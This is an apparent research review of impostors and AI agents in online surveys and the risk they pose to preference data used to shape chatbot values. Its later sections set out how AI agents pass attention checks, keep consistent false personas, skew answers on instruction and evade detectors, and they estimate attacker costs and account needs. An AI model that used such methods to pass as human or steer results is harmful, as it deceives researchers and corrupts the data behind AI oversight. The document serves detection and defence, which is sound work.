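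Bell and Gift had no service records to check the answers against, so a careless veteran could have failed. But carelessness does not explain why, on 17 April 2021, during the first round, the share of people who knew how to salute but described an impossible career jumped from 15.4% to 65.9%. The survey in that round ended as soon as someone got the saluting question wrong, so people could tell which question had screened them out. In the second round it continued for a while after a wrong answer, and the share who failed the question rose from 30.6% to 62.7%. Bell and Gift also found at least 73 suspiciously repetitive responses, in six waves. One person or a small group had probably entered many times, so the 81.8% is a share of responses rather than people.

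### Submarine licences and Holocaust denial

These studies all advertised for a particular kind of person. AI developers usually survey a cross-section of the public and then look at groups within it, so respondents have less to gain by lying, but the problem remains. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) describes a February 2022 test in which Pew asked members of an opt-in panel whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, which almost no one in the United States is. Among those who said they were Hispanic, 24% said yes, compared with 2% of everyone else. Among adults under 30, 12% said yes.

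Courtney Kennedy of Pew says in Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* that when people make a false claim about submarines, their claim to be Hispanic often appears to be untrue as well. The submarine claim alone does not prove this, because someone who ticks "yes" to everything will claim both whether or not they are Hispanic. People who falsely claim to be Hispanic may tick the box without reading, or they may think it improves their chance of getting through the screening. Either way, their answers don't show what Hispanic Americans believe.

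A widely reported poll shows how false claims of identity can hurt a group's reputation. In December 2023, The Economist and the polling firm YouGov reported that 20% of Americans under 30 in an opt-in poll agreed that "The Holocaust is a myth." The next month, Pew repeated the question word for word with 5,140 members of its probability panel, whom it recruits by writing to randomly chosen home addresses. Among those under 30, 3% agreed, the same as in every other age group. The opt-in poll also found that 48% of young adults opposed legal abortion in all or most circumstances, while Pew found 23%.

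YouGov's chief scientist, Douglas Rivers, told Undark that the survey team had relaxed its standards for people under 30 to get enough of them, and that about half of that group should not have been in the sample. Pollsters have an incentive to screen people less strictly when a group is scarce, which is another reason impostors are concentrated in such groups.

Based on Rivers's estimate, suppose half of the young respondents were genuine and answered like Pew's, with 3% agreeing. For the total to reach 20%, 37% of the other half must have agreed. The same calculation for abortion gives 73%. These figures are approximate, since the two panels surely differed in other ways too, but they fit people who agree with whatever statement they are shown. Pew points out that agree-or-disagree questions encourage this. It also found some real differences between the generations. For example, young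 adults were less likely than older ones to say Israel has a right to exist.

### How impostors change a group's apparent values

If genuine members of a group give an average answer v and impostors give w, the developer sees

(1 − s)v + sw

and the error is s(w − v). A larger sample does not reduce it. The proportion of impostors stays the same while the margin of error shrinks, so the wrong answer only looks more certain.

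The direction of the error depends on how impostors answer, which Sharpe Wessling and colleagues found varies. Some seem to give their own opinions. People who falsely claimed a Catholic upbringing agreed less than real Catholics with a remark by Pope Francis about building bridges instead of walls, scoring 3.38 on a five-point scale against 3.93. Impostors of this kind make a minority look more like everyone else. In the example with 100 real members and 198 impostors, suppose 90% of members but only 40% of outsiders want chatbots to follow some principle. About 57% of the group would appear to favour it, and a developer might conclude that its members had no distinctive view. The unweighted result for the whole sample would not change, because the impostors' opinions belong in it anyway.

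Others answer as they imagine members of the group would. When the researchers asked women to choose between phone cases, the women slightly preferred black to pink. The 35 men who had entered the study by claiming to be women preferred pink, although men who answered as men strongly disliked it. A reward model trained on those 35 men's choices as "women's preferences" would learn a stereotype, which is arguably worse than learning nothing about women. The same could happen with chatbots if people posing as members of an ethnic minority guess at what the minority finds offensive.

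Impostors may also try to look knowledgeable. In a study of fibre supplements for people over 50, 8% of impostors chose "none" of the products on offer, compared with 25% of people who really were over 50. A developer could perhaps correct for one of these habits, but would first have to know which one was affecting the answers, which Sharpe Wessling and colleagues think is very hard to predict.

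### Impostors in interviews

A conversation sometimes exposes a false identity more easily than a questionnaire does, but it does so late. *Navigating the challenges of imposter participants in online qualitative research* (Sharma, McPhail and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that advertised on Facebook for families of Australian children with neurodevelopmental disorders and offered a voucher worth 50 Australian dollars. The study received 254 replies within 24 hours. The researchers held one focus group with three people, none of whom turned on a camera, and two interviews that each lasted 15 minutes instead of the planned 30 to 45.

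The researchers became suspicious when all three members of the focus group asked to exchange their vouchers, which worked only in Australia, for a kind that could be used abroad. They then compared the participants' emails, which were nearly identical, and the voices of the two interviewees, who turned out to be the same person. They concluded that everyone who had replied was probably an impostor, and that a few people in Nigeria, Australia and the United States were posing as many, which makes this partly a Sybil attack.

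In a survey by Sharma and colleagues, nearly 80% of respondents said they were Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander, a group that makes up 3.8% of Australia's population. The researchers do not know why, but the impostors may have expected them to want Indigenous participants. If the team had been collecting values for a chatbot and reporting them by group, almost all the fraudulent answers would have been counted as the values of Indigenous Australians.

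Researchers cannot always tell from a video call whether someone has the identity they claim. Becca Muir, a doctoral student who received hundreds of suspicious emails when she advertised her own study, describes a project on young people with visible differences such as burn scars. Some applicants on video calls had no difference that the researchers could see and looked about 30, yet said they were 17. The problem continues. *Engagement and Influence of Food-Related Videos on Social Media*, a study of young adults in Britain and Jamaica, reports that researchers were suspicious of seven participants in its first two British focus groups, partly because they seemed not to know British supermarkets.

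It is hard to say how common this is. Comachio, Poulsen and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and counteracting fraudulent responses in online recruitment for health research*, reviewed 23 health studies, of which 18 reported fraud. Those studies excluded between 3% and 94% of participants as fraudulent or suspicious. But the review included only papers that described how they dealt with fraud, and researchers who have had problems with fraud are more likely to write such a paper. *A call for action on imposter participants* reports that up to 68% of researchers suspect impostors or fraudulent data in online research.

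### Fraud by the survey company

A researcher who buys a sample also has to trust the seller. In April 2025, US prosecutors announced that they had charged eight people connected with two market research firms, Op4G and Slice, with conspiring to bill clients $10 million for fabricated survey data. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Hampshire (*Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million*), the firms paid people they called "ants" to take surveys repeatedly while posing as ordinary participants. The defendants told the ants how to answer screening questions and how long to spend on each survey, and encouraged them to hide their locations.

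*Third Man Pleads Guilty* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire) reports that Ryan Stoudt, a sales executive at both firms, became the third defendant to plead guilty. *Plea Agreement* (U.S. District Court, District of New Hampshire, 2025) reproduces an email he sent his colleagues in March 2020 about a survey of adults with psoriasis or psoriatic arthritis. The email listed a target of 10,000 completed surveys, a payment of $6, and quotas for different kinds of patient, such as those who had stopped taking their medicine. The ants were the firms' employees, their friends and relatives, and recruits in countries including Serbia, India and Brazil. The firms sometimes mixed the invented answers with real ones, a practice they called "scrambling the eggs". Fabricated data helped bring in about 90% of their revenue over six years.

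Clients pay specialist firms to reach hard-to-find patients and usually have no other source for comparison. Prosecutors listed at least 64 victims, including Google, a children's hospital and several universities, according to WZID's *Rye man pleads guilty in multi-million dollar fraud scheme*. The fraud began in 2014 and came out only after a chief operating officer who joined Op4G in 2022 reported it.

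Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026) describes what happened to some of Op4G's academic clients. A journal retracted a study of how social media supports young adults with cancer because its authors had lost confidence in the data. David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, had used Op4G for a survey about mindfulness and learned from the FBI that no one could tell how much of his data was false. He collected all of it again, and the main findings held, with slightly different numbers. He was lucky that he was measuring mindfulness in general, since a study of what distinguishes one small group from another would have been more vulnerable to false data.

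### Money and other motives

Most of the fraud that researchers have measured is motivated by pay. The best evidence comes from the control groups used by Sharpe Wessling and colleagues. A quarter of the paid participants in their study for women had changed their stated gender to get in, while none of the 154 people in the control group did so. Comachio and colleagues cite an experiment in which larger payments drew more fraud. Financial need also plays a part. Fowler, Jiao and Pitts (2022), in *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers*, mention a worker who begged researchers to approve a payment because they needed the money to feed their child.

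Money can't be the only motive, because impostors also turn up in unpaid studies. Eileen Morrow, a researcher at NDORMS, a medical research department at the University of Oxford, says the motives are still unknown and could include boredom, curiosity or a wish to disrupt research for ideological reasons. Some people lie for fun. The political scientist Sunshine Hillygus told Undark that more than half of the respondents who claimed to believe in Pizzagate and other conspiracy theories were people her research had identified as trolls.

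There is very little evidence of people faking an identity to steer a result. None of the studies described here measured how often it happens, and the closest cases are ambiguous. Muir reports that a 2020 survey of LGBTQ+ parents attracted people who skipped the real questions, attacked the questions about gender identity and left offensive comments. They had an ideological motive, but they were protesting rather than trying to change the findings, which would have required answering like plausible parents. The researcher could spot them and remove their answers.

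A campaigner who joins a panel under a false identity to influence the results is much harder to catch than an impostor who wants money. Checks for contradictory answers, impossible claims and ignorance of basic facts about the claimed life would miss a campaigner who had read up on the group and kept to the same story. No one has much reason to go to that trouble for an ordinary market survey, but someone might do so to influence the values of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Developers can therefore expect impostors who want money, but they have no good estimate of how many want influence.

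### Honest people who give inconsistent answers

Checking for contradictions also catches people who have told the truth both times. Seven of the people who changed their answer about kayaks said they had bought one since the first survey. Sharpe Wessling and colleagues left these seven out of the 83%, though they might have been lying about the purchase too. Four per cent of the control group changed their answer about a Catholic upbringing when they had nothing to gain. People with one Catholic parent, or who went to a Catholic school but not to church, could reasonably answer either way. The mismatches over Latino and White identity among Prolific's members, mentioned earlier, are of the same kind.

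Impostors are even harder to identify when the claimed identity is a gender. Fowler and colleagues describe a project that tried to recruit more than 2,000 transgender people on Mechanical Turk to test questionnaires about eating disorders. Of the 2,413 people who agreed to take part, passed the attention checks and did not rush, 1,060 gave inconsistent answers about their gender, and the researchers gave up the project. Given how few people are transgender, the impostor formula suggests that many of the 1,060 were impostors. Some probably were not, since a trans woman might answer "woman" to one question and "transgender" to another, and a person's understanding of their own gender can change between two surveys.

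A developer who removes everyone with inconsistent answers will lose some genuine members, who will tend to be those with mixed, changing or hard-to-label identities. The remaining sample will fit the survey's categories more neatly than the whole group does. NORC, a survey institute at the University of Chicago, warns in its research review *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026) that overly strict exclusion can itself distort findings, and cites work in which some of the suspicious cases added to the diversity of the sample. Being doubted can also hurt participants. Muir reports that LB Klein, who met impostors while interviewing LGBTQ+ survivors of sexual and relationship violence, wrote that she did not want participants "to think I don't trust or believe them".

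## AI agents that answer surveys as people

Human impostors often give themselves away by changing an answer between surveys. An AI agent can record its answers and repeat them exactly, and it can cost a few cents per survey to run. Researchers largely agree that such agents can pass as people but disagree about how many already do, partly because they count different things.

### Three kinds of AI involvement

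In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish three cases that writers on the subject often confuse. In the first, a person takes the survey and asks a chatbot for help with some of the answers. In the second, a person gives an AI agent a survey link and the agent completes the survey. In the third, which is possible in principle, agents hold accounts in a managed panel, receive invitations and complete one survey after another without human involvement, while the panel company looks for fake members.

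Survey participants can easily get help from a chatbot. Keeping AI agents in a panel is harder, because their operator needs accounts with believable histories and has to avoid patterns that would link the accounts to each other. The damage also differs, because a person who asks ChatGPT about one question still reports their own age and ethnicity and probably most of their own opinions, whereas an agent that does the whole survey may invent everything.

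Some surveys lack the protection of a participant panel. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that opened in September 2025, which the researchers planned to advertise through clinics and social media. They expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the team suspected that AI had generated most of the responses. The same could happen to a public consultation on chatbot values that anyone can join through a link.

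### What Westwood's agent could do

The best-known demonstration is *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), in which Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, gave an AI agent a survey to complete. He ran each test 300 times, each time giving the agent a new age, gender, race, education, income, home state and political party. On 20 standard attention checks, the agent made ten mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It never claimed to have visited the moon or been elected president, so a question like Pew's about submarine licences would probably not have exposed it. When a question told humans to type 17 and AI systems to type the first five digits of pi, it always typed 17. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that few people can do, such as reciting the Constitution.

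The agent's answers generally fitted its persona. Reported rent rose with income, and personas over 65 with grown children reported spending no time at children's sports events. But no persona under 30 owned a home, which is a stereotype, since some young Americans do. The agent also named 74.8% of state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person.

He then told the agent to favour one political party in its answers but to keep reporting its own party accurately. About a quarter of the personas called themselves Republican whichever party he told it to favour. When he told it to favour the Democrats, 99% of all personas chose the Democrat for president in 2028, so nearly all the self-declared Republicans must have done so. With the instruction to favour Republicans, 97.3% chose the Republican. In another test, one sentence forbidding answers negative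 towards China cut the share of personas naming China as America's main military rival from 86.3% to 11.7%.

To show how few such responses would matter, Westwood took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. By his calculation, between 10 and 52 false responses would have changed which candidate was ahead, and 55 to 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error. If n real respondents favour the leader by a margin L, then m extra responses for the other candidate reverse the lead when

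m > L × n

The polls had 1,599 respondents on average. In a poll of that size, 10 responses overcome a lead of about 0.6 percentage points, and 52 overcome a lead of about 3.3. The number needed therefore depends on how close the race was, and 52 people answering dishonestly would have had the same effect as 52 agents. Agents make this cheaper, since Westwood estimates that one can complete a typical survey for about five cents, while a standard survey might pay $1.50.

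An agent can also distort results even when its operator only wants the survey payment. In a repeat of an experiment on support for military strikes, the agent usually guessed what the researchers were testing, and the effect they had predicted was 22.2 percentage points larger than among the original human participants. On a questionnaire about people's appetite for chaos, the agent never endorsed two of the statements, which Westwood attributes to safety training. Preference data from such agents would probably lean towards what the agent guessed the researcher wanted, and away from opinions its developer had trained it to avoid. A company that used the data to train a chatbot would partly be copying the values of an existing model.

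### Why a consistent false identity matters

Suppose 1,000 people vote on a principle, 50 of them belong to a minority, and 80% of those 50 support the principle. Then 20 AI agents join and vote against it. They lower support in the whole sample by at most two percentage points. If their personas match the population, about one of them will claim to belong to the minority, and support among the minority will appear to drop from 80% to 78%. If all 20 claim to belong, it will appear to drop to 57%. With 31 such agents, most of the minority would appear to oppose the principle.

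The identity has to stay consistent wherever the developer checks it, which may be in the panel profile, the screening questions and the survey itself. Sharpe Wessling and colleagues caught human impostors because they had answered honestly at first and later changed their answers to qualify for a study. An agent that starts with a false persona has no earlier honest answer to contradict. Westwood's agent remembered its answers only within one survey, but an operator could easily save the persona and reuse it for months.

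His partisan instruction was deliberately blunt. Republicans who nearly all back a Democrat would look odd to anyone who compared them with Republicans in other polls. But an operator could tell an agent to answer as a typical member of the group on everything except the one principle the operator cares about. This would also help the agent get into groups that a program such as Polis infers from votes, because an attacker has to vote like a group's members most of the time to be placed with them. How well this works depends on how accurately the model imitates the group.

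### The dispute over what this proves

Westwood's paper, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), won one of the journal's annual prizes, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). In early 2026 Van der Stigchel and colleagues extended the warning to online psychology experiments. Based on patterns in response times, they suggested that bots might already have entered one of their own datasets from Prolific.

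Westwood and Samuel Frederick replied in the same journal that contamination by AI was "real and substantial". They had audited one survey platform, using typing speed and pasting to detect AI. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that they also projected that AI assistance in 4.4% of responses could inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points. Pasted text suggests that an answer came from somewhere else, but it doesn't show that an agent took the survey.

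Rothschild and colleagues object that neither paper shows agents operating inside a panel. In their view, Westwood showed that an agent can get through a survey, but not that it can build up an account history and take part repeatedly without the company noticing. They single out Prolific and the survey company CloudResearch, which track members' identities, devices and behaviour over time. They also say there is no sign that Westwood and Frederick first used the known methods for discouraging AI help, so the reported rate is probably higher than a careful researcher would see.

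The objection about panels is a good one, and Westwood had conceded much of it. He wrote that attackers would have to create false accounts and that panels would have to select them, and he did not claim that agents dominate survey panels. He demonstrated the complete process, but to save time he generated most of the answers without having the agent fill in web pages.

Rothschild and colleagues also make a weaker complaint, that nobody can check Westwood's main claims because he withheld his code. According to Westwood's paper, the code that generates and analyses the answers is public, and he held back only the scripts that enter answers into the survey website. The same critics say that Westwood and Frederick published neither their questionnaire nor their sampling method. If so, that is a more serious gap, because readers can learn little from a reported rate unless they know how the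 researchers obtained it.

Prolific has a commercial interest in the outcome. One of the reply's five authors, Andrew Gordon, works for the company, and another, David Rothschild, used to advise it, as the reply discloses. PNAS rejected the reply in May 2026, and its authors then published it themselves. The same month, Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, wrote in *The AI agent debate in online research* (2026) that the threat was "more hypothetical than empirical" for now on the platforms researchers use. The company promises customers twice the cost of any response that turns out to come from an agent. These ties are a good reason to want independent measurements, but they don't undermine the distinction between completing one survey and staying in a panel, which Westwood's own caveats support.

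The psychologists partly retreat in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, where Van der Stigchel and colleagues accept a critic's demonstration that the response-time patterns they cited were not enough to establish that bots were present. But they stand by their warning that online studies are vulnerable, and provide videos of bots, created by prompting alone, completing three typical kinds of experiment.

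### How often researchers find agents

Gordon also led a comparison of survey platforms, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026). Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 providers, but about 16% of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The paper's revised abstract describes 13 samples from ten platforms and gives a range of 11 to 16% for Mechanical Turk.

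Even the flagged responses may not have come from modern AI. They were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, but when Gordon and colleagues gave AI agents the same survey, the agents scored higher than human participants on nearly every measure of quality. The team concluded that most of the flagged responses came from the kind of simple scripted bots that have existed for decades.

This design can count only agents that the detection tool recognises. Prolific built the tool and funded the study. In testing, the tool correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by agents and all 124 completed by people, but the agent surveys came from only five agents. The study would have counted any agent the tool missed as an unusually careful human. Retraction Watch reports that Westwood declined an invitation to join the study and that he objects that outsiders cannot test the tool. It also reports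 that the participants had high approval ratings, so the figures may not apply to new or less trusted accounts.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues published an independent measurement, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, in October 2026. These university researchers, a different team from the Zhang team at Meta, gave one survey to people on seven platforms and, for comparison, to 211 people whom research assistants tested in person. They counted a response as possible AI if it failed any of five tests. The best test flagged text that was typed too fast or too regularly, or was mostly pasted.

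| Where respondents came from | Respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested in person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

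The first row matters because real people sometimes fail. If the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of humans, the share of agents q follows from the share flagged f:

q = (f − 0.024) / (1 − 0.024)

This gives about 40% for Mechanical Turk, 18% for the Qualtrics panel and 4% for Prolific. The Prolific figure is based on 12 flagged people out of 200 and is not statistically different from the rate among people tested in person. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) therefore overstate the results in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, a commentary in the same journal, when they describe them as "significant penetration of AI bots in all major online survey platforms".

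These rates are still well above the 1% that Gordon and colleagues found outside Mechanical Turk. Part of the gap may come from people who used a chatbot or looked something up. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues acknowledge that people at home can fail the tests by pasting text or searching for answers, which people under supervision had less chance to do. The formula would count everyone who failed this way as an agent. The tests would also miss some people who used a chatbot for only part of the survey, so the study doesn't give an accurate count of either agents or people who used chatbots.

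Respondents who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47 when asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. On Mechanical Turk, the average fell from 2.33 to 1.22 once the researchers removed the flagged responses. The researchers take this as evidence that AI responses can shift a survey's findings. But some of the flagged respondents may have been people who use AI to complete surveys and sincerely see nothing wrong with it.

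Amazon permanently closed Mechanical Turk, the worst platform in both comparisons, on 30 September 2026. Data that developers collected there are still in use, and its workers may have moved to other sites.

Cost and inconvenience may have helped keep agents rare. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin gave surveys to the browser agents of Gemini, Claude and Perplexity (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). The agents sometimes refused on ethical grounds because surveys ask for personal opinions. Usage limits and subscription costs also made them less profitable than pasting questions into a chatbot. Both obstacles depend on the companies' current rules and prices.

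### How often people ask a chatbot for help

Estimates of how many survey-takers use chatbots vary widely. Westwood cites a study in which 34.3% of a Prolific sample said they had used AI on open-ended questions. In a pilot for *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 6% of 1,201 Prolific workers said they used AI to write or choose answers.

The 2025 preprint of *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* contains a frequently quoted claim that up to 45% of submissions contained "evidently LLM-mediated responses". The published version, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, explains that 45% of participants in a pilot had tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. People also copy and paste for other reasons, such as moving their own text, so the figure measures LLM use only indirectly.

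Sehgal and colleagues compared workers' ChatGPT histories with their records of submitted work, rather than relying on confessions or detectors. The 408 Prolific workers had donated their histories to an earlier study and agreed to share their work records as well. Those records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. The researchers looked for ChatGPT messages sent while a worker was doing a survey or other task, and had an AI model judge whether ChatGPT had supplied any of the answer.

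Workers had used ChatGPT for 7,100 submissions, or 1% of the total, and the rate did not rise over the period. Yet 68% of the workers had used it at least once. This partly explains why earlier estimates look so different. The average worker had made about 1,750 submissions, so someone who used ChatGPT once would count as a user but barely affect the data. Assistance also varies by task, and some of the higher estimates come from writing tasks where workers are more likely to seek it.

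Twenty-one workers, 5% of the total, made 64% of the assisted submissions. Sehgal and colleagues calculate that excluding them would lower the overall rate from 1% to 0.4%. Their figures imply that even these workers used ChatGPT on only about 5.5% of their submissions on average.

In 55% of assisted submissions, ChatGPT supplied content for a personal or subjective answer, such as an attitude or preference, which is the kind of answer developers collect when they gather values. Someone who asks ChatGPT which of two chatbot answers is better and submits its choice reports ChatGPT's preference as their own. Assisted submissions were also more common in longer and better-paid studies, so their share may be above 1% in collections like PRISM, in which people hold several conversations and rate the replies.

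Workers rarely lost pay for using ChatGPT. Researchers approved 99.6% of ChatGPT-assisted submissions for payment, almost exactly the rate for unassisted ones. Sehgal and colleagues found payment decisions for 60 cases in which they had confirmed that the study prohibited AI, and the worker was paid in all of them.

The study examined only ChatGPT histories, so it would have missed any use of other chatbots, and 76.5% of the workers used another one more than once a month. However, all 408 workers used ChatGPT every week, compared with about 63% of a broader Prolific sample, which may have raised the rate. A chat history would not necessarily record a separate agent that took surveys on its own. People running many false accounts would also have had little reason to volunteer. Of the 2,884 people eligible for the earlier study, 767 donated their chat histories, and 425 of those later shared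 their work records.

### What a motivated attacker would need

All these measurements describe people who mostly take surveys for money. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues asked outside experts to build agents that could escape detection. The tests caught all six agents whose designers had not seen the tests. A seventh agent, whose designer knew the tests and could practise on the survey, passed every test it attempted. It cost $6.23 per survey, while the survey paid $1, so running it would lose money.

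Tchernichovski and Jacoby are not reassured by this protection because the cost of running agents has fallen so fast. Even at current prices, it does little to stop someone who wants to change a result. At $6.23 each, the 52 responses in Westwood's polling calculation would cost about $324, and the 71 false members who could block a principle in the earlier Polis example would cost about $442. Building the agent and obtaining accounts would cost extra, but these are small sums for a company or government that wants to influence a widely used chatbot.

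A low average rate can also hide a single attack. Fifty agents would supply nearly 5% of the answers in a collection with 1,000 real participants, but less than 0.01% of a set of submissions as large as the one Sehgal and colleagues studied. Agents based on one model may answer too much alike, and Tchernichovski and Jacoby suggest watching for answers that become less varied as the share of agents grows. However, fifty agents might be too few to reduce the variety noticeably.

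For an AI agent, getting into the sample is probably harder than completing the survey. If a panel picks participants at random, agents must make up about 5% of the panel to make up 5% of the sample. Sehgal and colleagues report that Prolific had 101,954 active workers in the United States and 12,785 in Canada, so an attacker would need about 5,400 false accounts to control 5% of a random American sample, but only about 670 for a Canadian one. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues examined how the platforms with low failure rates enrol people and concluded that their procedures seem to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once.

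An attacker needs fewer accounts if places go to whoever responds first, as they do on Prolific when a Global Dialogues round recruits in regions with few panel members. An agent can watch for new studies day and night, so the attacker might need only a few more accounts than responses. Enrolment checks offer no protection if the sample company is dishonest. Op4G and Slice had to recruit and coach people to fill in surveys under false identities, and a firm running the same fraud today could use agents instead.

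## Screening and recruitment, and whom they exclude

Developers can check a participant's device, answers, official records and past work. Most of these checks look for signs of fraud or carelessness, and genuine people sometimes show the same signs.

The most direct comparison of screening methods is *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), which uses a November 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 US adults from an opt-in marketplace. It tests three ways of finding bogus respondents, Pew's term for people who make no effort to answer truthfully: trap questions, automated prescreening by CloudResearch, and matching people to a national list of voters. Pew let everyone finish the survey even if they failed a check, so Mercer could calculate how the results would have looked without the people each method flagged.

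| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| The same, among people who said they were Hispanic | 13% | At most 2% | 3% | 18% |
| The same, among people aged 18 to 29 | 10% | At most 2% | 4% | 25% |
| Gave a poor written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | Almost unchanged |
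| Average effect of the order of answer choices | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Harris's lead over Trump among voters | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

Many of the 15 questions concerned uncommon traits, so hardly anyone answering truthfully would say yes to ten of them. Pew also showed the choices in different orders to different people. Careless respondents tend to pick choices near the top of a list, while careful ones would have given much the same answers in any order.

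### Devices, locations and duplicates

When someone opens a survey link, the software can record details of their device and browser and their IP address, which identifies their internet connection and gives a rough location. CloudResearch's prescreening system, Sentry, checks this information and then asks a few short questions. Of the 5,369 people who failed Sentry in Pew's survey, 10% had a duplicate IP address, 7% failed a check for fraudulent behaviour and 1% failed another technical check. The questions caught far more of them, with 70% giving a poor written answer and 47% saying yes too readily.

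Location checks can catch people who take part from abroad. Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, found that 5% of workers from a crowdsourcing site had foreign IP addresses, most often in the Seychelles and India. Removing them cut the share of bogus respondents from that site from 7% to 4%. But some customers of the phone company Verizon in the northern United States appear to be in Canada because of where an agency administers their IP addresses. A virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location, can also make a foreign fraudster look American or an American who values privacy look like a fraudster. Cho, Lewis and Broden Arciprete (2025), in *Striking a Balance*, suggest asking participants to turn off their VPNs during verification.

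Farash, Sienkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable spam detection and prevention in a community-engaged public health survey*, describe a survey in New York State that received 20,451 records in 2022, of which the team judged only 3,861 authentic. Within a week of opening, the survey had hundreds of records from people who claimed to be Deaf, a veteran, and Amish or Mennonite all at once. Advisers from each community thought these were very probably fake. The team added reCAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from programs, but 1,000 or more new records a day kept arriving. The two most effective measures were to stop paying online participants and to block all foreign IP addresses. The team could not reliably limit access to its own region, so impostors elsewhere in the country could still take the survey.

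Researchers also use IP addresses to find duplicates. Farash and colleagues warn that removing every duplicate would exclude genuine people who live together or use the internet at a library or coffee shop. The rule presumably affects people without internet at home the most. It would also miss a Sybil attacker who used a different IP address for each account.

Closely related IP addresses can still be a useful warning about a whole sample. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin report that 40.8% of participants from Mechanical Turk had them, compared with none from Prolific. This suggests coordination but doesn't prove that any particular worker was a fraud.

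### Trap questions

Some trap questions tell people which answer to choose. Kennedy and colleagues used one that asked people to pick "Silver", and 84% of bogus respondents did so. 87% of the bogus respondents also passed another common check, which flags people who finish too fast. Someone who takes surveys for money has good reason to read well enough to avoid disqualification.

For its 2024 survey, Pew instead asked about things that almost nobody has done, as it had with its question about submarine licences. Six percent of respondents said they used Fizzypress, a social media site that Pew had invented, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. Eight percent said they had served on a Polar-class icebreaker, of which the United States built only two. Nine percent said they had received payments in 2023 from the United States Railroad Administration, which closed in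 1920. A retired railway worker might confuse it with the agency that pays railway pensions, but such mistakes cannot explain 9% of the sample.

Mercer flagged anyone who said yes to at least one of the four trap questions. Removing these people nearly eliminated implausible yes-saying, which is unsurprising because someone who says yes to everything also fails the trap questions. The other two measures are a fairer test, and on both, removing the flagged people eliminated roughly half the problem.

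Prescreening did about as well but removed 3,406 more people. Many of them were probably answering in good faith, since removing them brought so little improvement. Mercer could not count the errors directly, because nobody knows which respondents were bogus.

Trap questions of either kind will miss careful impostors who make only one false claim, as well as AI agents like Westwood's. Answers to questions that test knowledge of a group or place are harder to fake, but they can spread. Farash and colleagues added a question that required local knowledge, and the false participants soon found a plausible answer and gave it repeatedly, whichever county they claimed to live in.

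### Written answers and AI detectors

False participants used to be easy to spot from their written answers. Kennedy and colleagues asked people what they wanted elected leaders in Washington to get done. Two thirds of the plagiarised answers came from biographies of George Washington, apparently because some people had pasted the question into a search engine. In Pew's 2024 survey, poor answers included "Pizza" and strings of random letters. Only 1% of answers looked as if AI had written them, though Mercer notes that subtler AI-written answers may have gone undetected.

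*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) tested six existing detectors of AI-written text on a new benchmark called ASURRE, which combines AI responses with human answers to three surveys from before 2020, when people could not yet have used a chatbot to write them. Each detector's score is the chance that it rates a random AI response as more suspicious than a random human one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

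The best detectors scored between 0.79 and 0.93 when AI had written answers from the questions alone. Scores were mostly between 0.55 and 0.74 when AI had polished a person's own answers. When an AI agent imitated a particular respondent throughout a survey, most scores were between 0.50 and 0.65, close to chance.

Wang and colleagues did better by looking at patterns across all of a respondent's answers. In one survey, for example, agents typically answered ten optional questions where people answered two. Agents' answers also varied less in length. A detector that used these patterns averaged 0.75. When set to wrongly flag 5% of people, it caught 27.7% of agents, compared with 12.0% for the best existing detectors.

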